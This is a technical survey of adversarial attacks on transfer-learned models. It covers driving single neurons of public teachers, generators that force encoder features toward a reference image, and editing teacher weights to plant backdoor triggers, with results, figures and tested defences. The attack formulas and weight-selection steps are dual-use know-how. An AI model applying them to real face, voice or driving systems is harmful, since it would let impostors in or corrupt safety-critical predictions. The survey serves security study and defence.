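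The ReLU term makes the task much easier. VGG-Face applies its own ReLU after this layer, so a neuron at −300 reaches the head as zero and doesn't need to change. With β = 0.01, an ordinary squared error would still add 900 to the loss for that neuron, a hundred times as much as for a neuron at +30, which does disturb the head. Most of the optimisation would then go into raising harmless neurons back to zero. With the ReLU in the loss, a neuron at or below zero adds nothing to the loss or its gradient, so each step works only on the neurons that are still positive and on the one to be driven up. Rezaei and Liu found the ordinary squared error very inefficient and warn that it may never produce a working image.

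The loss has no term that keeps the image close to where it started, so there is no perturbation budget. The starting image hardly mattered. On one student model that recognized five faces, Rezaei and Liu needed 18 images to trigger all five classes when they started from a blank image, 19 from random noise and 18 from a photograph of a celebrity.

Making all 4,096 images takes about 205 million optimisation steps, but none of them involves the student. The attacker can therefore make the images once for each teacher and try them on every student built from it.

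### How much the attacker controls

The attacker can choose which neuron to drive but not which class the student model predicts, because the weights w_ji are in a head the attacker has never seen. The only way to learn which class a neuron triggers is to submit the image and see the prediction. An attacker who wants a particular class has to try neurons until one triggers it, then repeat the search for the next student, whose head has different weights.

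Rezaei and Liu measured this in two ways on students that recognise people from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs of well-known people. "Attempts" in the table is the average number of images they submitted before the student had assigned at least one to every class with more than 99% confidence. "Accepted" is the share of images that the student assigned to any class with that confidence. The figures for 5, 10 and 15 classes are averages over 50 students, each trained on a random choice of people. The figures for 20 classes come from a single student.

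| Classes | Attempts, balanced training set | Accepted, balanced | Attempts, unbalanced training set | Accepted, unbalanced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 48 | 87.8% | 63 | 90.2% |
| 10 | 150 | 83.1% | 265 | 86.3% |
| 15 | 323 | 82.1% | 451 | 85.3% |
| 20 | 413 | 79.2% | 2,836 | 82.9% |

If any enrolled face opens the door, the first image has roughly a four in five chance or better of working, so limiting the number of attempts gives little protection. An attacker who must pass as one particular person would need about 25 attempts on average, even if all 20 classes came up equally often, so a lock that closes after five failures would usually stop the attack.

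The classes do not come up equally often. If they did, the attacker would need about 13 images to see all five classes and about 91 to see all twenty. The measured averages of 48 and 413 are around four times as high because a few classes come up for most of the neurons and others for very few. The number of attempts also varies widely between students. For five balanced classes, the standard deviation is 42.5 attempts, nearly as large as the average.

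An unbalanced training set makes this worse. The largest class in the experiment was George W. Bush, with 530 photographs, and the smallest was Alejandro Toledo, with 39. Rezaei and Liu found that classes with more training images had slightly larger weights on average, so more neurons triggered them. That raised the share of accepted images by a few points, but hardly any neurons triggered the small classes, and one of the 20 classes did not appear until the attacker had gone through more than two thirds of the images. They also trained students on random groups of five people and found that the more unevenly the photographs were divided among the five, the more uneven the triggered classes tended to be. The attacker can therefore most easily impersonate the people with the most photographs in the student's training set.

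A head with more than one new layer is only slightly harder to fool. With five balanced classes, going from one new layer to three reduced the share of accepted images from 87.8% to 85.7%, while the student's accuracy fell from 99.1% to 95.5% because it had too little data to train the extra layers. The number of attempts needed to hit every class rose from 48 to 257. Rezaei and Liu explain that each added layer spreads the single large value over several neurons, which makes some classes hard to reach. Confidence stays high because a huge activation still produces a huge gap between the logits. If the added layers use ReLU and have small biases, multiplying the input features by twenty multiplies the logits by about twenty.

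### Against a query-based attack, and on speech

An attacker without the teacher could still attack the student directly by sending it slightly different images and using the reported probabilities to find which changes help. ZOO, a 2017 method, does this. Rezaei and Liu compared ZOO with their own attack, using a student that accepts an image only above 99% confidence. They also submitted photographs of strangers as a baseline.

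| Attack | Queries to the student, per image | Accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Driving one neuron | 1 | 87.8% |
| ZOO, after tuning | 1,036,800 | 76.1% |
| A stranger's photograph | 1 | 12.6% |

With its default settings, ZOO reached only 18.2%. The single-neuron attack also needs 50,000 passes through the teacher for each image, but the attacker runs them privately, so the student's owner can't see or limit them. All three rates count an image as a success if the student accepts it as any person. The comparison therefore shows how much knowing the teacher helps an attacker who will settle for any class, but doesn't measure how hard it is to reach a chosen one.

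The attack also worked on speech. The teacher was a small network trained to recognise ten spoken digits, and the students recognised spoken commands such as "left" and "stop". With five commands, 98.2% of the crafted inputs passed at 99% confidence, and it took 37 attempts to trigger every command. With 15 commands, the rate fell to 84.2% and the attempts rose to 812. Rezaei and Liu attributed this rise to the ten digits, which were part of both the teacher's and the student's tasks. The digits had strong connections to the existing neurons, so the remaining commands were hard to recognise and to trigger.

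In another speech test, the researchers varied the number of training recordings for each of six commands from 50 to 2,000. The student's accuracy improved from 77.6% to 92.0%, but the attack worked about as well throughout. Between 95.0% and 97.8% of the attack inputs passed, and it took 13 to 21 attempts to hit every command. The network takes a table of numbers that summarises the frequencies in a sound, and the researchers altered that table directly instead of producing audio. A real voice lock computes the table from a microphone signal, so an attacker would also have to find a sound that produces the right numbers.

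### Inputs that look like nothing in the training set

A crafted image need not look like the person it impersonates, or even like a face, so the attack suits systems that no human watches. Its features are also unusual. On ordinary photographs of faces, Rezaei and Liu found that the most active neuron had an average value of 23.86, and the highest value was 47.22. The attack's target value is 1,000, about 21 times that maximum. They tested three defences that might exploit this difference.

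The first is to refuse any input with an activation above a threshold of about 50. This stops the attack as designed, but an attacker who knows about the check can aim lower. Rezaei and Liu report effectiveness of 0.0007%, 0.058% and 0.27% when aiming for activations of 50, 100 and 200. These figures are hard to interpret. One image out of 4,096 is 0.024%, so 0.0007% cannot be a share of one full set of images. Averaging over many students could give smaller numbers, but the units may simply be wrong. Three images out of 4,096 is about 0.0007 as a fraction. If the printed figures are fractions, the three results would be 0.07%, 5.8% and 27%.

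The difference hardly matters at a threshold of 50, because the attack almost always fails on either reading. It matters more at a looser threshold, which a developer might choose because, as Rezaei and Liu warn, a strict one could reject many genuine users. At 200, the attack would almost always fail on one reading and succeed about a quarter of the time on the other. The attack also counts as effective here only if the student accepts the input with high confidence. In the two-class example, an activation of 50 still makes its class the top one, with 82% confidence, so a student that accepts its top class at any confidence would not be protected, despite the low success rates.

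The second defence is a reject class. The developer trains the student with one more output, for "none of these people", using photographs of strangers. This kept out all the strangers it was meant for, but 78.2% of the crafted images still got in, compared with 87.8% without the extra class. ZOO's success rate rose to 81.0%. Adding more strangers to the training set helped against the single-neuron attack but made the student less accurate. At the lowest rate Rezaei and Liu reached, 41.4% of crafted images got through and the student's accuracy dropped to 87.7%. The new output is one more row of weights in the same linear head. It protects the student only on the neurons where its weight is the largest, and training on photographs of real strangers doesn't make its weights large everywhere.

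The extreme value machine is an existing classifier for tasks where unknown inputs are common. It models how the feature vectors of the training images are distributed and accepts an input only if its features fit, instead of adding up weighted neuron values. It rejected every crafted image because one huge value among zeros is far from the features of any real face. Its accuracy was 95.6%, lower than the ordinary student's. It accepted 7.4% of strangers' photographs as enrolled people, compared with 12.6% for the confidence threshold and far fewer for the reject class. In their survey *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (2019), Rezaei and Liu again recommend classifiers that consider the distribution of the features. None of the three defences they tried was best against both strangers and crafted images, and they tested the extreme value machine only on images made to fool a linear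 head. An attacker who knew about it could try to make the features look more natural.

### Later tests of the idea

Other researchers have since limited how much the image may change, and have mostly tested only whether the student makes a mistake. In *Renofeation*, Chin, Zhang and Marculescu (2020) ran the attack on students built from ResNet-18 for five tasks, including recognising dog breeds and bird species. They always drove the first neuron towards 1,000, and let each pixel change by up to 0.4 of the full brightness range (102 of 255 levels), which is easily visible. They used ordinary squared error without the ReLU term, which would make little difference on this network because its penultimate features cannot be negative.

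When only the head had been trained, the students misclassified 86% to 96% of the altered images whose originals they had classified correctly. Networks of the same design trained from scratch on the same tasks misclassified 3% to 7%. This is the most useful control in the work on single neurons because it shows that the attack depends largely on shared features with the teacher, even though the changes to the images were large enough that they might have confused any classifier. These rates count any misclassification, so they do not show whether the images all ended up in one class, as the linear argument predicts.

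The attack has since become a standard test of how many weaknesses a student inherits. In *ReMoS*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) chose it as one of the strongest known attacks and compared it with methods that try to activate neurons throughout the network. On fully fine-tuned students, images aimed at the penultimate layer caused errors 75.5% of the time on average, against 51.9% for the other methods. They suggest that later layers can correct a disturbance in the middle of the network, but a disturbance at the penultimate layer goes straight into the head. *Reusing Deep Neural Network Models through Model Re-engineering* (2023) repeated their set-up with two networks and five tasks and found an average error rate of 73%.

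A much smaller change to the image can also be enough. In *On the Adversarial Vulnerabilities of Transfer Learning in Remote Sensing*, Bai, Tian and colleagues (2025) studied student models that classify aerial photographs by land use, such as harbours and forests. They picked a neuron at random and computed a single pattern that raises its activation on 5,000 everyday photographs while changing each pixel by at most 16 brightness levels. Adding this pattern to every aerial image reduced the students' accuracy by 63 percentage points on one collection and 70 on another, averaged over four teachers. Raising the activation of twelve neurons, chosen for their strong statistical dependence on one another, increased the drops to 76 and 80 points.

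Bai and colleagues also varied the value they aimed for. For one neuron of ResNet50, whose average on ordinary photographs is 0.25, the student's accuracy under attack was:

| Value aimed for | Student's accuracy |
|---|---|
| 0.25 | 86.5% |
| 0.44 | 58.2% |
| 0.64 | 27.8% |
| 2.2 | 5.3% |
| 10 | 17.6% |
| 100 | 8.8% |
| 500 | 15.2% |
| 5,000 | 18.4% |

The best target activation was 2.2, ten standard deviations above the neuron's average. Targets in the thousands did not help, probably because such a limited change to the image cannpush the neuron that far. The comparison is not quite even, since the optimiser took more and larger steps for the higher targets. Even a target of 0.64, only about two standard deviations above average, was enough to make the student wrong most of the time.

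This weakens the activation check as a defence against errors in general. Rezaei and Liu's low figures at modest activations count only confident acceptance, while Bai and colleagues count any mistake, which requires much less activation. A check could still work if it compared each neuron with its own normal range. In the examples Bai and colleagues plot, the attacked neuron's values are clearly separate from its values on clean images. A single threshold for the whole layer would have to be far lower here than the 50 that suits VGG-Face.

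Not all of the damage comes from the student's use of the chosen neuron. When Bai and colleagues applied the single-neuron patterns to students built from other networks, which have no copy of that neuron, accuracy on the first collection still fell by 27 to 44 points on average, depending on the network that supplied the pattern. Those students may have learned similar features independently, or the patterns may simply be disruptive.

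Nakka and Alahi (2025), in *NAT*, argue for similar features. They examined an earlier attack whose generator is meant to push all the features of a middle layer away from their original values. In practice it strongly disturbed one neuron (here, a whole channel, the grid of values that one detector produces across the image) and left 424 of the layer's 512 largely untouched. It also drew nearly the same circular texture on every image. They therefore trained a separate generator for each neuron of that layer in VGG16, ranked the generators using one other network, and kept the best 40.

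They tested these generators on 41 networks that other groups had trained on ImageNet. None of the networks was a student adapted to a new task. Changing each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, the top-ranked generator altered the predicted class of 84.0% of images on 16 convolutional networks, compared with 71.5% for the best earlier method. When the attacker could try ten generators and needed only one to work, the rate was 93.9%. On seven transformers, whose internal design is very different from VGG16's, one generator changed 25.0% of predictions and ten changed 44.9%. The attacker still cannot choose which class the network predicts.

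## Training a generator to attack a public encoder

Wang and colleagues' attack runs a new 2,000-step optimisation for every pair of images. An attacker who expects to alter many images can do that work in advance by training a neural network, called a generator, to output a perturbation for any image in a single pass. Lei and colleagues published a targeted attack of this kind in May 2026. Their generator's perturbations give every image nearly the same features as one reference image.

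Most of the encoders in this work are self-supervised, meaning they learned without class labels. One common method shows the encoder two versions of each photograph, cropped or coloured differently, and trains it to produce similar features for those two versions and different features for other photographs. These encoders output only feature vectors, so an attacker has no class scores to manipulate.

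### Untargeted attacks on the features

In *Headless Horseman*, Abdelkader, Curry and colleagues (2020) tested whether an attacker needs class scores. They altered images from CIFAR-10, a collection of tiny photographs in ten classes, to move each image's features away from the average features of its own class and towards those of the other classes. No pixel changed by more than 8 of 255 brightness levels. The attack reduced the accuracy of separately trained networks of the same design to 10.6%, compared with 11.0% for an attack that used class scores.

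They then attacked a student with a frozen ImageNet teacher, using no information about the student's classes. They pushed each picture towards an ImageNet class that the teacher scored as likely. The student's error rate rose from 22.1% to 66.2%. Random noise of the same size raised it to 44.4%, so about half of the increase required no knowledge of the teacher. Wang and colleagues had almost never succeeded with attacks through the teacher's class scores, but they had made the smallest change that fooled the teacher. The better result here supports the suspicion that the size of the change mattered.

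*Downstream-agnostic Adversarial Examples* (Zhou, Hu and colleagues, 2023) extended the attack to self-supervised encoders. Its generator always receives the same input, so it produces a single perturbation, which the attacker adds to every image. Training moves the features of the altered images away from those of the originals and changes the images' fine texture. When the perturbation could change each pixel by at most 10 brightness levels, average success rates ranged from 61% to 88% across encoders from fourteen training methods. A visible patch covering 3% of the image had a higher success rate on most of these encoders.

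In *Attacking Attention of Foundation Models Disrupts Downstream Tasks*, Silva, Becattini and Seidenari (2025) went back to computing a perturbation for each image. They attacked transformers, which use attention to set how much each part of an image influences the others. Their perturbation redirects attention to parts that mattered little before and also displaces the final features. A change of 2 brightness levels was enough to fool three image classifiers on 97% to 98% of images. Displacing the features harmed classification more, while redirecting attention did more harm to captioning and depth estimation, which depend on where things are in the picture.

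An attacker using any of these methods can cause errors but cannot choose the resulting class. In February 2026, *Zero-Sacrifice Persistent-Robustness Adversarial Defense for Pre-Trained Encoders* still assumed that attackers of public encoders would attempt only untargeted attacks.

### A generator for one reference image

To make the attack targeted, Lei and colleagues choose a reference image x_r before training. Write f for the encoder and G for the generator, so that the altered version of an image x is x' = x + G(x). The loss has two parts:

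L = α · ‖f(x') − f(x_r)‖ + ‖x' − x‖

The first part of the loss pulls the features towards those of the reference, and the second keeps the change to the image small. Training runs ordinary images through the generator and the encoder, then uses backpropagation to adjust the generator's weights while keeping the encoder's fixed.

A larger α allows more visible change to the image in exchange for a closer feature match. With α = 2, the value Lei and colleagues recommend, changing the image by one more unit lowers the loss only if it brings the features more than half a unit closer. With α = 5, that threshold falls to a fifth of a unit. The researchers found that the changes became noticeable at α = 5, and that images looked quite different from the originals when they removed the second part of the loss, which penalizes changes to the image.

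They also clip every perturbation to a limit ε, but they never give its value. A limit of around 10 brightness levels would have kept the images close to the originals even without the second part of the loss. They therefore probably set a loose limit and relied mainly on the loss to hide the changes. The only evidence that people would overlook the changes is a set of example pictures, and the success rates aren't directly comparable with those of attacks whose limit is known.

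### How often it works

The main experiment used ten ResNet-18 encoders trained on CIFAR-10 by different methods, one of which, SupCon, uses labels. Each student was a frozen encoder with a new head trained on one of three datasets: CIFAR-10 itself; STL10, which has larger photographs of mostly the same kinds of object; and ANIMALS10, which has ten kinds of animal. The table gives the average targeted success over the ten encoders.

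| Generator trained on | CIFAR-10 students | STL10 students | ANIMALS10 students |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 100.0% | 93.4% | 60.8% |
| STL10 | 99.3% | 94.8% | 88.6% |
| ANIMALS10 | 99.4% | 95.4% | 97.7% |

Even an attack that did nothing would score about 10% on CIFAR-10 and STL10 and about 6% on ANIMALS10, because some images already belong to the reference's class. On CIFAR-10, when the students assigned every altered image to that class, they were still right about 10.2% of the time.

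The average was 60.8%, but success rates varied widely between encoders. Generators trained on CIFAR-10 succeeded on 98.3% of ANIMALS10 images with SupCon's encoder, but on 21.2% with MoCo v3 and 26.7% with MoCo v2+. These students have the same encoders as the CIFAR-10 students, so the likely weak point is the generator, which was trained on tiny pictures and then applied to very different ones. Optimising each image separately avoids this problem because it uses the image the attacker will submit. Training the generator on more varied photographs avoids most of the problem, as the last row of the table shows.

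Lei and colleagues obtained similar results with a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-10. Success rates were between 87% and 99.9% in seven of the nine combinations of datasets, but only 53% and 56% when generators trained on CIFAR-10 and STL10, respectively, attacked the ANIMALS10 student. The most realistic test used CLIP ViT-B/32, a version of OpenAI's CLIP, which was trained on a very large number of captioned images. Success rates were at least 97% in eight combinations and 67.7% in the ninth, apparently the generator trained on CIFAR-10 against the ANIMALS10 student.

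The attack also works on image search, which doesn't use a head. A search system compares the features of a query image with those of stored images and returns the closest. Average success rates ranged from 80% to 99.9%, and were again lowest for generators trained on CIFAR-10 and tested on ANIMALS10.

### One perturbation for every image, or one for each

A single perturbation that works on every image would be more convenient, since the attacker could compute it once and add it to each one. Lei and colleagues tested this by replacing the generator with one pattern and optimising that pattern directly, using ANIMALS10 as the attacker's images.

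| Students | One shared perturbation | One perturbation per image |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 34.9% | 99.98% |
| STL10 | 76.1% | 99.92% |
| ANIMALS10 | 9.1% | 99.97% |

A simplified encoder shows why sharing is a handicap. Suppose f is linear, so f(x) = Ax for some table of numbers A. Adding the same δ to every image then gives

f(x + δ) − f(x_r) = f(x) − f(x_r) + Aδ.

An image's features match the reference exactly only if the shift Aδ equals f(x_r) − f(x), which differs from image to image. A shared δ can at best move the average of the images' features onto the reference, and it leaves them as spread out as before. A generator can give each image its own shift. Using a shared δ is much less of a handicap in an untargeted attack, which only has to move each image out of its own class.

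Real encoders are not linear, and a strong pattern can outweigh the image it is added to. That may be why the shared perturbation reached 99.9% with one encoder, VIbCReg, on STL10. With another, BYOL, it scored between 0% and 1.3% on all three datasets. These rates are below the baseline with no perturbation, so the pattern must have been strong enough to move the images, but into the wrong class.

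The averages in the table cover only seven of the ten encoders. The three left out include W-MSE and MoCo v3, the two on which the generators trained on ANIMALS10 did worst. Across all ten, those generators averaged between 95% and 99%, still far above the shared perturbation.

Even so, a targeted attack does not need a separate perturbation for each image. In *AnyAttack*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2024) trained a generator whose input is the features of the reference image, not the picture to be altered, so each reference yields one perturbation that is used for any picture. They allowed changes of up to 16 brightness levels and tested the results on a CLIP encoder that they had not used in training. The test was text retrieval, which requires much finer distinctions than sorting images into ten classes. In 48% of cases, a search for text matching the altered picture returned a caption of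 the reference image among the first ten results.

### How to measure the distance between features

The choice of distance in the loss turned out to matter as much as the generator. Lei and colleagues compared Euclidean distance with two alternatives on six encoders, using generators trained on CIFAR-10. Averaged over the encoders, the results were:

| Measure in the loss | CIFAR-10 students | STL10 students |
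|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 100.0% | 95.3% |
| Cosine distance | 51.8% | 58.5% |
| InfoNCE | 11.0% | 10.3% |

Cosine distance ignores the lengths of feature vectors, but length can change which class a linear head with biases predicts. Suppose a reference image's features add 3 to the logit for class 1 and 2 to the logit for class 2, and the biases are 0 and 0.5. The logits are 3 and 2.5, so the head predicts class 1. A feature vector that points in the same direction but is a fifth as long has a cosine distance of zero from the reference. Its logits are 0.6 and 0.9, so the head predicts class 2.

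The individual results fit this explanation. Nine of the twelve success rates with cosine distance were either 0% or 100%, as expected if the generator sent all the images to nearly the same point, on one side of a class boundary or the other. With the NNCLR encoder, the rate was 100% for the CIFAR-10 student and 0% for the STL10 student, which has a different head. Euclidean distance was not always better, though. With MoCo v3 on STL10, its success rate was 73.4%, compared with 100% for cosine distance.

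InfoNCE is a loss that developers use to train many self-supervised encoders. It compares the similarity s_r between an item and its intended match with the similarities s_j between that item and all n candidates, which include the match and a number of wrong answers, called negatives:

InfoNCE = −log( exp(s_r/τ) / (exp(s_1/τ) + … + exp(s_n/τ)) ), where τ is a constant.

The loss is low only when the match is much more similar than the negatives. Zhou and colleagues could use it for their untargeted attack by treating each original image as a negative for its altered version, which pushes the two apart. In the targeted attack, every image should match the same reference, so there are no natural negatives. If the other altered images served as negatives, complete success would make all the similarities equal and give a loss of log n, the same as for features that carry no information. Success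 at the floor of about 10% is therefore expected. Zhang, Ye and colleagues trained successfully with a loss of this form, but they gave each altered image in a batch a different reference, so the rest of the batch supplied real negatives.

### Who chooses the class

Lei and colleagues tested whether their results depended on the choice of reference image by trying nine more from ANIMALS10 with the SupCon encoder. Average success over the three datasets ranged from 84% for a butterfly to 100% for a sheep, and they concluded that almost any image can serve as the reference.

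But neither CIFAR-10 nor STL10 has a class for butterflies, sheep, elephants or spiders, all of which were among the nine. With the spider as the reference, 98.0% of the altered CIFAR-10 images still counted as successes, because they only had to get the same class as the reference. The attacker made these images share whatever class the student gives a picture of a spider, but did not choose that class, and Lei and colleagues do not report which one it was.

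An attacker can choose the class only by using a reference image that belongs to one of the student's classes and that the student classifies correctly, as Wang and colleagues did. This conflicts with Lei and colleagues' assumption that the attacker knows nothing about the student's task. The conflict may be minor in practice, because an attacker can often guess that a traffic-sign student has a stop-sign class, and a single query with the reference image would reveal the class the student assigns to it.

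### Earlier targeted attacks on encoders

Lei and colleagues describe their attack as the first targeted attack on pre-trained encoders, but Wang and colleagues had already matched a reference image's features in 2018. The 2018 attack worked on one image at a time and used teacher models trained with labels. However, its loss uses neither labels nor class scores, so it would apply unchanged to a self-supervised encoder.

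Zhang, Jha and colleagues (2023), in *Adversarial Illusions in Multi-Modal Embeddings*, had earlier made targeted attacks on encoders trained without class labels. They attacked ImageBind and AudioCLIP, which turn pictures, sounds and text into comparable feature vectors. They adjusted an image or sound x' to minimise 1 − cos(f(x'), f(y)), where y could be a piece of text. The students were zero-shot classifiers, which have no trained head and pick the class whose features are most similar to those of the input. Cosine distance suits these classifiers because they also compare only the directions of feature vectors. The attacks succeeded more than 99% of the time, and an attacker could name the desired class in words, without having an image of it. As a defence, Akbarian, Baninajjar and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Illusion*, passed inputs through generative models and report that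 this reduced success on ImageBind to near zero.

*AnyAttack* also combined a trained generator with a freely chosen reference image, more than a year before Lei and colleagues did. Its generator accepts any reference without retraining, whereas theirs works only for the reference it was trained for. Their contribution is therefore narrower than they suggest. They showed that a generator that adapts to each image can hit one reference almost every time, across many kinds of self-supervised encoders and with ordinary trained heads.

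### Encoders the attacker does not have

A generator trained on one encoder can also work on others. Lei and colleagues trained generators on four of their encoders and tested each on nine, all with CIFAR-10 images. Their averages of 61% to 83% include the encoder that each generator had trained on, where success was always 100%. Without it, the averages are:

| Generator trained on | Average on the eight other encoders | Lowest | Highest |
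|---|---|---|---|
| SimCLR | 80.6% | 19.6% | 99.9% |
| MoCo v2+ | 79.1% | 42.5% | 99.4% |
| SupCon | 76.2% | 54.5% | 99.3% |
| SwAV | 56.4% | 3.6% | 93.3% |

This is much better than Sabour and colleagues' 2015 results, in which other networks often misclassified the altered images but seldom assigned them the reference's class. But the conditions were easier. All nine encoders had the same design and were trained on the same photographs, there were only ten classes, and the changes to the images may have been larger. When Silva and colleagues tested untargeted perturbations made with CLIP's transformer encoder on a CLIP encoder of a different design, only about 6% of the images failed to retrieve a correct caption as the first result.

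Perturbations transfer considerably better when they are optimised against many encoders. In *X-Transfer Attacks*, Huang, Erfani and colleagues (2025) optimised one shared, untargeted perturbation with a limit of 12 brightness levels and tested it on nine CLIP encoders not used in the optimisation. With a single source encoder, the perturbation removed 48% of the tested encoders' zero-shot accuracy on average. With 16 sources it removed 69%, and with 64 it removed 76%. To save computation, Huang and colleagues used only a few encoders at each step, mostly those against which the perturbation had been least effective so far. They also made targeted versions, which steered the answers of image-reading chatbots towards a chosen text.

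Researchers have also used this approach against models whose encoders are secret. Zhang, Jha and colleagues started from perturbations made on public encoders and refined them with queries to Titan, a commercial encoder from Amazon, fooling it on 42% of their examples. In October 2026, *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* described a method that matches a reference image's features on several public encoders at once. The method adjusts each encoder's weight according to how the match is progressing, then transfers the result to closed models that accept images and text.

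An attacker may have even less in common with the student. In *Can Targeted Adversarial Examples Transfer*, Inkawhich, Liang and colleagues attacked classifiers that shared neither an encoder nor any classes with their own networks. They first sent some of their own images to the classifier and recorded its predictions. If it classified most of their lizard images as snakes, for example, "lizard" could stand in for "snake". They then altered each image, changing pixels by at most 16 brightness levels, so that its features in their own networks resembled those of the stand-in class. The table gives targeted success for some of these pairs, averaged over six classifiers, alongside results for an attack on the class scores of the same networks.

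| Class aimed at | Stand-in class | Attack on features | Attack on class scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any dog | Spaniel | 69.2% | 13.8% |
| Large vehicle | Small vehicle | 65.3% | 6.2% |
| Snake | Lizard | 56.5% | 12.3% |
| Beetle | Spider | 5.7% | 2.5% |
| Large vehicle | Boat | 2.1% | 1.1% |

Attacking the features was far more effective whenever either attack worked well. But the success rates are mostly well below those for a shared encoder, and the attacker can't choose the target class freely because some classes have no good stand-in. The classifier's answers also don't reliably show which stand-in will work. Boats were among the strongest matches for large vehicles but almost never worked. Success also depends on the starting picture. With lizards standing in for snakes, the attack got 84% of monkey pictures classified as snakes, but only 32% of clothing pictures.

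## Modifying the teacher's parameters

An attacker who can only alter inputs must work with the features the teacher already computes, and for some pairs of images, no small change to one will make its features match the other's. If the attacker publishes the teacher, they can modify its parameters to change the features instead. A developer who downloads the tampered model and trains a student on clean data unknowingly carries the collision into the student.

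A backdoor is a hidden fault that makes a model misclassify only a trigger, an input or pattern that the attacker has chosen. The model behaves normally on ordinary inputs. *Backdoor Attacks and Countermeasures on Deep Learning* (Gao, Doan and colleagues, 2020) lists six points where an attacker can plant one: the software libraries, an outside company that trains the model, a pre-trained teacher, the collection of training data, training shared among several parties, and the model after deployment.

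An attacker must tamper with a teacher before the developer downloads it, often without knowing what the student will be used for. Three designs from 2018 and 2019 differ mainly in what the attacker must know by then. In Ji and colleagues' design, the attacker must already have the exact input that the student will misclassify. A latent backdoor works on any input, but the attacker must guess one of the student's classes. With the programmable trojan, the attacker can choose both the input and the class at the time of the attack.

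### Editing weights for one chosen input

In Ji and colleagues' attack, the trigger is an ordinary, unaltered input, such as a photograph of the attacker. The attacker also needs one reference input from the class that the student should assign to the trigger, but doesn't know the student's head, its training data, how many classes it has or which layers the developer will retrain. The attack changes a small share of a clean teacher's weights. It keeps the architecture, because a developer could spot a different one by checking the model's specification.

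Write x_a for the trigger and x_r for the reference. The attacker first makes noisy copies of both, because the picture that reaches the student may be slightly blurred or noisy. Noise spread evenly over a picture could destroy the parts that identify it, so Ji and colleagues compute a mask m, with a value between 0 and 1 for each pixel i, and make each copy as

copy_i = m_i · x_i + (1 − m_i) · noise.

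The method searches for the mask that preserves as little of the image as possible while keeping the teacher's original classifier confident of the image's class. The copies then have in common the parts that matter for classification and differ everywhere else.

The next step finds the features that stay steady across the copies. Each feature gets a saliency score,

s_i = μ_i / σ_i,

where μ_i is the feature's mean over the copies and σ_i its standard deviation. A feature with a mean of 6 and a deviation of 0.5 scores 12, while one with the same mean and a deviation of 3 scores only 2. The attacker keeps the k features with the largest absolute scores, which gives a set I_a for the trigger and a set I_r for the reference. When Ji and colleagues compared the top 64 features of ten random speech recordings, the sets had little in common. That helps the attacker, who wants to move one input's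 features and leave the others alone.

The attacker then rates every weight w in one chosen layer. Its positive impact is

P(w) = Σ_{i in I_r} (∂f_i(x_a)/∂w) · s_i(x_r) − Σ_{i in I_a} (∂f_i(x_a)/∂w) · s_i(x_a).

The first sum measures how far an increase in w would strengthen the reference's salient features in the trigger, and the second how far it would strengthen the trigger's own. The negative impact,

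N(w) = Σ_{i in I_r} |(∂f_i(x_r)/∂w) · s_i(x_r)|,

measures how much any change to w would disturb the reference. The attacker has no other data from the student's task, so N(w) also has to serve as an estimate of the damage to all other inputs.

A weight qualifies if the size of P(w) is above the θ-th percentile for its layer and N(w) is below the (100 − θ)-th. With θ = 95, it must be in the top 5% on the first measure and the bottom 5% on the second. If the two measures were unrelated, one weight in 400 would qualify. The attacker changes each qualifying weight to w + λ · P(w), where λ sets the step size, then recalculates everything and repeats. The attacker stops when the trigger's features no longer move or no weight qualifies.

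This procedure pushes the trigger's features in a useful direction but doesn't measure their distance from the reference's features, so steps that are too large can overshoot. Ji and colleagues saw success fall when λ was too high, and explained that a single reference input gives only loose guidance. The trigger's features usually end up matching the reference's only partially.

### Skin, speech, faces and steering

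Ji and colleagues tested the attack on three kinds of student, with 100 triggers for each. Every trigger was an input classified correctly by a student built on the clean teacher, and the reference was another random input. The table shows the results at θ = 95. The attack succeeded at these rates even though the developer retrained all the layers.

| Student's task | Teacher | Targeted success | Average confidence | Accuracy lost on teacher's task | Accuracy lost on student's task |
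|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skin lesions, 3 classes | InceptionV3 | 98% | 0.865 | 0.1% | 0.3% |
| Spoken digits | Pannous speech model | 96% | 0.943 | 0.2% | 0.6% |
| Faces, 500 people | VGG-Face | 97% | 0.903 | 0.2% | 0.3% |

The face result is the strongest evidence of control, because there were 500 people to choose from. When a trigger worked, its noisy copies worked too. The accuracy losses are small enough that a developer would probably attribute them to normal variation between training runs.

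With θ at 65, many more weights qualified. The attack's success rate fell to between 80% and 83%, and it did more damage, reducing the speech teacher's accuracy by 5%. With θ at 99, too few weights qualified, and success fell to 76% on skin lesions and 67% on faces. An attacker can also build several triggers into one teacher. With ten skin-lesion triggers, all ten worked in 90% of trials, and the student's accuracy fell by 1.2%.

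Ji and colleagues compared edits to different layers of the speech model. Edits to the fourth and fifth layers had to be large to affect the features, so they seldom worked and did a lot of damage. The seventh layer needed the smallest edits, but the student's training tended to undo them, so the sixth layer was the best compromise.

They also removed a quarter or half of the filters from the face teacher, retrained it and attacked it again. At one setting of λ, going from the half-size network to the full one raised attack success by 28% and the student's accuracy by 13.3%. They attribute this to a large network having enough spare capacity to memorise one exception without disturbing anything else. The smaller networks were also worse at recognising faces, though, so the experiment doesn't separate capacity from the quality of the features. Either way, a developer who shrinks the teacher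 to resist the attack loses accuracy. Adding random noise to the weights involves a similar trade-off. Enough noise to reduce attack success on skin lesions to 88% also reduced the student's accuracy by 7.5%.

The last test used a driving system with three feature extractors, one each for the left, centre and right cameras, and a small network that turns their combined features into a steering angle. The attacker had only the centre picture of a scene and tampered with the extractor that received it. The squared error of the predicted angle was 0.22 on the triggers, compared with an average of 0.018 for the clean system. When the tampered extractors instead received only the left and right pictures, which were not the trigger, the error still reached 0.18, probably because the three cameras capture much the same scene. The error rose to 0.67 when the attacker supplied all three extractors,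 tailored to all three pictures.

These figures measure how wrong the angle was, not whether the attacker could choose the angle. The tampering was also easier to notice than in the other tests. In the first arrangement, the average error on ordinary scenes rose by 0.0035, or about a fifth.

### Why the head hardly matters

The attack worked with several head designs. On skin lesions, the success rate was 99% when the head had two fully connected layers, 94% when it had a residual block and 80% when it had a convolutional layer. Of the tampered teachers, 73% worked with every design. For speech, the success rates were between 91% and 94%, and 78% of the teachers worked with every design.

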